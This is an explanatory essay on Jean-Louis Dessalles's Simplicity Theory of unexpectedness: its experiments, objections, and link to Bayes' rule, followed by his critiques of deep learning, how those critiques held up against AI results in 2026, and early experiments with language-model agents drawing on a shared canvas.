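In one story, a customer buys a phone and then receives an offer that would have made it cheaper. If such offers arrive every two months, producing one at a particular minute means selecting one of 86,400 minutes, which takes 16.4 bits. Locating an offer ten minutes after the purchase takes only 3.3 bits, so the difference, U, is about 13 bits. U drops to 10.5 bits after an hour and 2 bits after two weeks. Participants preferred ten minutes to an hour by 29 votes to 4, and an hour to two weeks by 28 to 6. They also preferred a town with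 4,444 inhabitants to one with 4,000, by 35 to 1.

The version with the highest predicted unexpectedness beat the version ranked second in 17 of 18 stories, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The version ranked last lost every comparison. This is a good result, but many of the answers are obvious without a theory. Dimulescu and Dessalles reply that people also know at once which sentences are grammatical, yet linguists still have to explain why. A bigger worry is that the participants whose choices agreed best with the majority won a USB stick, which rewarded guessing what others would find interesting.

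In one exception, a speaker insults the cartoon character Patrick Star just as his boss walks by. The theory predicts that the story is best if the boss is also called Patrick Star, but participants liked plain "Patrick" almost as much, and one explained choosing something "less interesting but more credible". In the story that went against the theory, the treasury takes a 400-euro fine from an account, and participants preferred a balance of 401 euros to one of exactly 400, by 20 votes to 13.

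Saillenfest and Dessalles (2015), in *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments*, looked for a case where people judge how likely something is but probability theory gives them little help. In their example, a woman accuses a man of publishing her manuscript as his own, and says she hid her name in it. The accusation is more convincing if her name is long and the first letters of the chapters spell it than if her name is short and the rule for finding it is complicated. Simplicity Theory explains this directly, since in the more convincing case a short rule yields a long name.

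For the experiment they used a copied passage instead, and asked people online to choose between pairs of details. They report 352 participants, although their breakdown by gender adds up to 382. As predicted, participants thought plagiarism more likely when the books were shorter, when the passage was longer and when it appeared in one piece. They also thought it more likely when the copy was on page 5 of the man's book than on page 122. This last result is the most interesting, because a small page number takes fewer bits to state but has no obvious bearing on probability. The page number in the woman's book, however, made no significant difference. Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest that some people thought a plagiarist would avoid her opening pages. But if participants were considering how a plagiarist would behave, that may also explain the page-5 result.

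Dessalles and Sileno used existing data to see whether people produce simple things more often. A small program with six operations, such as "repeat" and "increment", measured the complexity of common passwords. It gave 10.4 bits to "123456", the most popular. The program had no dictionary, so it gave 42.5 bits to "iloveyou", the eighth most popular. They also used search engines to count web pages containing each number from 0 to 2050. Round numbers were far more frequent than their neighbours, but neither of their two models fitted the counts well. One treated numbers as strings of digits, which made 1111 and 1234 simpler than 1000. The other made 500 and 1000 too simple because it treated round numbers as landmarks.

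These data concern only description complexity, so even a perfect fit would not confirm that interest depends on Cw – C. The outside research has the same limit. In the study *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, 151 people made up necklaces to teach certain patterns, and their necklaces were simpler than chance would produce. A model in which teachers try to rule out wrong interpretations also captured this tendency. The experiments on U itself that Dessalles lists on his website all have him as an author. No independent group has yet tested his formula against a rival account of interest.

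### Objections

A common objection is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. No program can find the shortest description of every object, because it would have to try out programs that never stop. Dessalles replies that people don't need the shortest description, only the best one they can find in a limited time. Anyone who can count will notice that 122333444455555 is "n repeated n times", a description that takes fewer than 9 bits instead of 50.

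This answers the mathematical objection but raises a practical one, because C now depends on what the researcher assumes about the observer. After the experiment with the fine, Dimulescu and Dessalles suggested that 401 might be simple after all, because people can read it as "400 and 1", much as 1001 nights sounds more distinctive than 1000. They planned to test this. But if researchers can choose the description after seeing the result, the theory becomes hard to refute. The password program has less of this problem because it applies the same operations to every string.

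Complex things can also surprise us. Dessalles argues that an exceptionally complex object can still be described briefly, because its complexity singles it out as "the most complicated one." This explanation works as long as the observer has noticed that the object is an exception.

Another oddity is that the probabilities can add up to more than 1. Two unremarkable lottery draws both have a U near zero, so the formula gives each a probability near 1. Dessalles says this is no problem, because p measures how improbable an event seems after it has happened, and only predictions have to sum to 1. That is consistent, but it means p is not a probability in the mathematical sense and one cannot use it to place bets.

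The distinction causes trouble when Saillenfest and Dessalles try to explain errors in people's predictions. Gamblers avoid numbers that have recently won. In a lottery with 1,000 numbers, a typical number takes 10 bits to describe, but a recent winner may take only 2 because it can be described as "the one from four weeks ago". A second win therefore seems too unexpected. In this case, people apparently use U to judge a future event.

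People also think a former Green activist is less likely to drive a big SUV than to drive a big SUV that runs on LPG, a cleaner fuel, even though every LPG SUV is an SUV. Saillenfest and Dessalles explain that the cleaner fuel makes the story easier to believe, which lowers Cw. But if the added detail is that the car is red, Cw and C rise equally and U stays the same. They still expect most people to call the red SUV less likely, because people also consult Cw on its own. The theory doesn't yet specify when people use U and when they use Cw, so it can accommodate either answer.

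### Bayes' rule

Many cognitive scientists describe reasoning under uncertainty with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis M after an observation O. In *Unexpectedness and Bayes' Rule* (2022), Sileno and Dessalles conjecture that the rule is a special case of unexpectedness. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

log 1/p(M|O) = log 1/p(O|M) + log 1/p(M) – log 1/p(O).

They read the first two terms on the right as Cw. To produce a symptom, for instance, the world must produce the disease and then, from it, the symptom. The last term corresponds to C, because an efficient code gives short descriptions to things one meets often. The left side is then U.

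Simplicity Theory differs from Bayes' rule in that the cause has to come before the effect and the observer automatically takes the simplest cause, while Bayes' rule works for any hypothesis. C also covers things nobody has seen before, which have no frequencies. The argument for the correspondence is based on the form of the equations and includes no new data.

They apply it to the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be likely if the defendant were guilty. On their account, the mistake arises when guilt is plausible to the prosecutor and about as easy to describe as the evidence. This could well happen when the prosecutor has only a few suspects in mind.

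Sileno and Dessalles (2023), in *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness*, admit that the theoretical basis of unexpectedness "remains largely unexplored". Besides the link with Bayes' rule, they suggest that people use unexpectedness to detect when the world has changed. If memory is like a pile in which each new observation goes on top, common things will usually be near the top, so their position roughly indicates how frequent they are without any counting. If something turns up much sooner or later than its usual position suggests, the old estimate may no longer hold. Their third conjecture relates unexpectedness to the mismatch between the disorder of the environment and the variety of states the observer can distinguish.

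## What Dessalles says artificial intelligence lacks

One of Dessalles's main complaints about current AI is that it doesn't search for short descriptions and so, if Simplicity Theory is right, cannot identify what deserves attention. He criticized current AI at length in *Des intelligences TRÈS artificielles* (2019). His chief target is deep learning, in which training adjusts a network of many layers of simple units to a large set of examples until it gives the desired outputs.

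The book begins with AI researchers' broken promises, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human task within 20 years. Dessalles blames these failures on machines' lack of common sense. Ghiskier and Moulai report that he calls much of today's technology "zombie AI" because it has know-how without knowledge. A planet follows an ellipse without knowing what an ellipse is, and he asks whether a network that labels a picture "cat" knows what a cat is.

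Dessalles's comparison of a network to a planet is memorable but weak as an argument. A planet can only follow an ellipse, whereas one would judge whether a network knew about cats by what else it could do with them. His case therefore depends on his examples of what networks fail to do.

### Matching inputs to outputs

In *Is there intelligence in artificial intelligence?*, a 2021 essay for The Conversation, Dessalles calls a neural network "nothing more than a matching machine". It matches pictures with words, or a customer's profile with a decision about a loan. This matching is useful because it is continuous, meaning that a slightly different input gives a slightly different output. A network can therefore recognize a horse that was not in its examples, or a horse in a noisy picture. Dessalles compares this to learning by heart, except that the network also fills in the gaps between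 its examples.

Continuity helps less where small differences matter. In a more technical article, *From Reflex to Reflection*, Dessalles (2019) gives the example of a criminal investigation, where two similar crime scenes may point to completely different suspects. The article lists ten limits of deep learning, some of which concern how networks learn. A child learns about four new words a day, many of them so rare that the child may not hear them twice before puberty, while a network needs a huge number of examples. Dessalles learned what a "buffet plate clip for wine glass" was from a single example, because he already knew that guests at a stand-up buffet have trouble holding a plate and a glass while they eat.

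He concedes that statistical systems can sometimes learn from one example too. One program could recognize a new character in other people's handwriting after seeing it once, but it first needed long training in the same domain, learning how people write the characters of various alphabets.

His least familiar objection is that a traditional network would learn to recognize faces just as well if someone rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same way, because nothing in its design favours one arrangement over another. Engineers usually count this as a virtue, because it makes the method general. Children, however, would have trouble learning a language in which the second and third words of every sentence had changed places, because this would break up the phrases they expect to hear. The objection applies less to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and are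 built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

Other examples are about structure. Most people see the pattern in 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and continue it with five 5s. Dessalles thought a statistical system might offer 4, 4, 3, 4, since the sample contains mostly 4s and some 3s. He added that it was hard to think of a loss function (the measure of error that a network learns to reduce) that would let a network solve such riddles. In the reports published with *From Reflex to Reflection*, one referee objected that some recurrent networks had begun to detect structure. Dessalles accepted this and added a reference, but he maintained that networks could not handle structures that were partly new.

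He also thought that networks had no access to meaning. They could not infer that an animal dead on Tuesday will not be alive on Wednesday. They also could not find the general rule for "behind the car", which is more ambiguous than "behind the rock" because a car has a front and a back. He wrote that a network trained to play Go would not detect that its opponent had played a stone of the wrong colour.

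### How contrast works

Dessalles's favourite example is a face with one eyebrow missing. People see at once that something is wrong and can say what it is. A standard neural network still recognizes a face, because the missing eyebrow changes only a small part of the picture. Dessalles argues that a machine needs contrast, which means comparing the face with a prototype, to notice that the eyebrow is missing.

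The machine first finds the typical face closest to the one in front of it and subtracts one from the other. It then expresses each difference in standard deviations, to compare it with normal variation, and discards the small ones. Only the missing eyebrow should remain. This result is still an image, so the same network can in principle learn to recognize it and attach the word "eyebrow" to it.

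Discarding the small differences is the crucial step. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels. Slight noise moves every pixel half a standard deviation from its typical value, while erasing an eyebrow moves 100 pixels by four standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. If distance from the typical face is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the noisy face is 50 units away and the face without an eyebrow only 40, so the noisy face counts as stranger. If the machine ignores every difference below two standard deviations, the noisy face's distance falls to zero, while the face without an eyebrow is still 40 units away.

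Contrast would also allow a network to reject a label. Dessalles points out that an image recognition network treats everything as more or less a cat, so when it chooses "dog" it has not ruled out "cat". With contrast, it could find that the animal differs from a typical cat mainly in size, and conclude that the animal is too big to be one. For a house without a door, contrast would pick out the missing door. A reasoning program could then use Dessalles's procedure for producing arguments to address the problem of how people get in.

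He uses the same operation to explain words such as "small". The word describes the result of comparing a galaxy with a typical galaxy, or a bacterium with a typical bacterium. It cannot stand for a fixed set of objects, because a small galaxy is not a small thing. In a Télécom Paris slideshow, Dessalles asks what "on" means when a car is on the road, a city is on the map and a fly is on the ceiling. He concludes that intelligent behaviour "must be computed in part on the fly".

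The method's weak point is the choice of prototype. A face in profile shows only one eyebrow and differs strongly from a typical face seen from the front, but nobody finds it odd. The machine has to compare it with a typical profile. Dessalles says the method works when the object is close enough to its prototype. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the prototype.

### Relevance as a missing mechanism

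Contrast finds differences, but a machine must also determine which ones matter. Dessalles proposes using the drop in complexity from Simplicity Theory to do this. Singling out one face among a million normally takes about 20 bits. "The one with a missing eyebrow" may do it in far fewer, so the eyebrow is relevant. Two moles 9.2 mm and 17.7 mm to the left of the left eye may identify a face just as well, but stating the exact measurements takes as many bits as the description was supposed to save.

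He applies the same principle to coincidences. On 10 September 2009, a machine on Bulgarian television drew the lottery numbers 4, 15, 23, 24, 35 and 42, which had also come up in the previous round. The second draw can be described simply as "the same as last time". Dessalles predicts that the repeat would have been less striking after three and a half months, but that a gap of exactly one year would have made it more striking than that, because "one year" is shorter to describe. A system that only measured how rare the event was would miss these differences. He also suggests that a film service could recommend a film to a viewer who shares the heroine's name, whatever that viewer has watched before.

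Something simple for a person may not be simple for a machine. Dessalles would give our sense of simplicity to machines whose results people need to understand. He doesn't think machines should always share it, because it may be of little use for tasks such as finding meaningful patterns in DNA.

In 2019 he wrote that both mechanisms were still mostly theoretical. The first version of the article had little more than a page on them, and a referee complained that its criticisms of deep learning were not new. Hubert Dreyfus, Harry Collins and others had already published similar critiques of AI. The referee's complaint seems fair for much of the list, but the two proposed remedies are more distinctive.

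### Revolt, jobs and responsibility

Dessalles thinks that people who fear a machine revolt overestimate what neural networks do. In the 2021 essay, he recalls that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates worried about AI getting out of control and replacing humanity. He argues that a huge gap separates neural networks from true AI, and that more computing power and data are unlikely to close it. He doesn't claim that machines will never be creative, and notes that computer-made works had sold for nearly half a million dollars and that a program called MuseNet could produce passable imitations of Rachmaninoff.

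Dessalles leaves open the possibility of true AI, which he wrote in 2019 would depend on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. His reassurance therefore applies only to the techniques he describes. It also assumes that a machine would need something like human intelligence to be dangerous, but a system that notices nothing odd about a face can still cause serious harm. The book does discuss more ordinary dangers in a chapter on the real and imagined risks of AI.

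In 2019 Dessalles also wrote a magazine article titled "Artificial intelligence: who should fear for their job?" His account of matching suggests that long training does little to protect a job. He says in the 2021 essay that doctors, pilots and Go players often decide by instinct after seeing many examples, and that networks imitate this part of their work best. Ghiskier and Moulai found the book's treatment of work inadequate and recommended reading it alongside Antonio Casilli's study of the little-seen workers behind supposedly automatic systems.

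In the title of a 2021 chapter, Dessalles asks whether a robot that can calculate its responsibility will be responsible for its acts. Such a calculation is possible at least in outline, since Sileno, Saillenfest and Dessalles had published a computational model of moral and legal responsibility in 2017. But a program could correctly estimate how much people would blame it and still lose nothing if they did. The computer scientist Laurent Simon makes a similar point in *L'IA est-elle vraiment intelligente ?* (2026), an interview for the newsletter of the research laboratory LaBRI. He says that people are ready to stand by their choices, while AI can confidently say false things without any consequences.

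Dessalles kept to his position as the technology changed. In July 2022, Télécom Paris announced an interview in which he spoke of intrinsic limits to current AI techniques. In June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the newspaper Les Échos published a piece with a headline describing AI as "not yet... intelligent". In it, he named the capacity to be surprised as a fundamental difference between humans and AI. This is his latest known public statement on the subject, and it is harder to refute than his earlier examples because a machine can pass many tests without ever being surprised.

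### The claims in late 2026

Many of the earlier examples are now out of date. Current chatbots can continue the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and explain the rule. They can also add 32 and 73, which Dessalles had said a network could not learn to do, and they correctly say that dead animals stay dead.

Results on much harder problems support the same conclusion. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have looked this answer up, and a proof is a demanding form of reasoned argument. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score. That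 run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one. In March, the best models had scored below 1%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that networks cannot deal with structures that are new to them.

Dessalles has a good reply, since he said that intelligence requires processing when a question is asked as well as associations learned in advance. Unlike the image classifiers of 2012, current systems often produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. AI arguably improved because engineers added the kind of processing he had asked for.

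But anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal. A neural network produces the intermediate steps, and its training began with next-word prediction. Developers got these results without building in a separate mechanism for contrast or complexity drop. The network may have learned to do something similar by itself, but if so, Dessalles was wrong about what networks can learn. His general claim that matching needs a supplement has held up better than his predictions about which tasks would remain out of reach.

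Explanation is a less clear case. Dessalles said that networks could not give reasons such as "too big to be a cat". Chatbots now give such reasons easily, but Simon said in May 2026 that AI tools still could not examine their own reasoning and report it in detail. He could be right, because although models write out their reasoning at length, the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

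The claim about surprise needs a different kind of evidence, because Erdős had already decided that his question was worth asking, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 had decided that their environments were worth exploring. Even asking a model what is odd about a face tells it that something is odd. A fairer test would be to give a model a long list of lottery draws, ask for the average of the numbers, and see whether it mentions that two consecutive draws are identical. A person who noticed would almost certainly say so. If models reliably mentioned the repeat, without also remarking on draws that nobody finds interesting, Dessalles's best remaining example would no longer hold.

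### Attempts to build the missing parts

Dessalles and his colleagues have tried to give machines some of these abilities directly. With Pierre-Alexandre Murena and Antoine Cornuéjols, he worked on a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter: if abc becomes abd, what does ppqqrr become? Most people say ppqqss. Other possible answers are ppqqrs, which changes only the last letter, and ppdqrr, which replaces the third letter with d. Their principle is to choose the answer that gives the shortest description of all four strings together. With ppqqss, each string can be described as a series of groups, and one short rule, "move the last group one letter forward", covers both changes.

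The same principle applies to grammar. A program given the Latin pair *rosa* and *rosam* should work out that *vita* becomes *vitam*. Given the German pair *setzen* and *setzte*, it should turn *lachen* into *lachte*. Murena, Marie Al-Ghossein, Dessalles and Cornuéjols published a method for such word analogies in 2020. One example can be enough because the program looks for a short transformation rather than a frequent one. This makes the method a useful contrast to deep learning, although chatbots can now solve such puzzles too.

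Etienne Houzé's work with Dessalles, Ada Diaconescu and David Menga is closer to the problem of relevance, because the system has to pick out what matters without being given a puzzle. A smart home records a stream of mostly routine events, and in 2022 they used algorithmic information theory to rate how memorable each one was. A related project bears on one of Ghiskier and Moulai's objections, that the book did not discuss the difference between correlation and causation, which they thought AI could not grasp. From 2021 onwards, Dessalles worked with Kanvali Fadiga, Houzé and Diaconescu on finding causal relations in smart homes, partly through interventions. For example, switching on a heater and observing the result can reveal a causal relation that past records may not establish.

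The longest-running experiment takes place on a shared canvas. Olivier Auber created the Poietic Generator in 1986 as a game without rules or a goal, in which each player controls one part of a picture that everyone can see. Saillenfest, Dessalles and Auber (2016), in *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour*, used a much simpler version with 25 cells, each black or white and under the control of its own agent. The agents looked for simple patterns that differed from the last one they had reached. If H is the number of cells that have to change, the generation complexity is

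Cw = H × (2 log₂5 + 1),

because it takes 2 log₂5 bits to say which cell and one bit to say which colour. This is about 5.6 bits for each cell. An all-black picture takes 1 bit to describe, a diagonal 4 bits and a line 7. The agents preferred patterns with a large difference between the two complexities, but they also took into account how far away a pattern was and ignored those that needed more than seven changes.

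When no pattern was attractive, an agent changed colour at random half the time. A single change could make a pattern attractive to all the other agents. For example, the agents moved from a plain picture to a diagonal on the same background in 20 of 27 cases. Over time they produced almost every pattern on the list, without anyone telling them which to draw. Saillenfest and colleagues call this an elementary form of creativity. It is very limited, because the researchers supplied the list of simple patterns and the agents could not add to it.

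Language models do not need such a list. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, ran the game with 9 to 25 language-model agents in sessions of about an hour. Each agent controlled a 20 × 20 pixel grid and could see the whole canvas. At first, Auber asked them only to observe what was happening and do something together. They produced elaborate individual drawings but no shared picture. Auber then limited how many words they could use to describe the canvas, and told them to copy a neighbour if they could not describe it within the limit. Their drawings began to converge.

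In the next phase, he replaced the word limit with an instruction to maximize unexpectedness. A separate agent estimated the unexpectedness of the whole canvas and reported it to the drawing agents, which now built on one another's work. An eye became part of a face, and an oval next to a cat-like shape became part of what could be read as a cat drinking milk. The scene took many pixels to produce but only a few words to describe, which makes it unexpected under Simplicity Theory.

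These results give Dessalles some support, because the agents worked towards a common picture only when they were given the criterion. But the word limit had already brought their drawings together, so unexpectedness was not the only thing that could do so. The agents also often misread "simple to describe" as "visually plain" and reduced part of the canvas to a circle or a line, although a detailed cat is easier to describe than an irregular blob. This suggests that they did not fully share the human sense of simplicity, even when Auber asked them to use it. They also saw only the previous step of the game, which probably made planning harder.

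In the last phase, Auber kept this instruction and also scored each agent on how well it predicted the effect of its actions. All the agents could see the ranking and choose to follow the best predictors. Temporary leaders emerged, and others took their place when a new pattern appeared elsewhere on the canvas. Auber likens this set-up to the version of Dessalles's model of social signals in which nearly everyone competes. But his agents follow one another without needing consent, which seems closer to the one-sided version. He says he cannot yet tell which pattern his agents fit.

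Auber describes the experiments as preliminary. The cost of running the models kept the groups small and the sessions short. The visible ranking may have helped create the leaders, although agents already imitated some of their peers more than others in the phase with the word limit. The agents that drew, observed and predicted all used the same language model, so they may have found one another predictable only because they were alike. Auber also did not control for an agent's place on the canvas, its place in the prompt sequence or the wording of its instructions. He suggests repeating the experiment with hidden scores and a different model as the judge.
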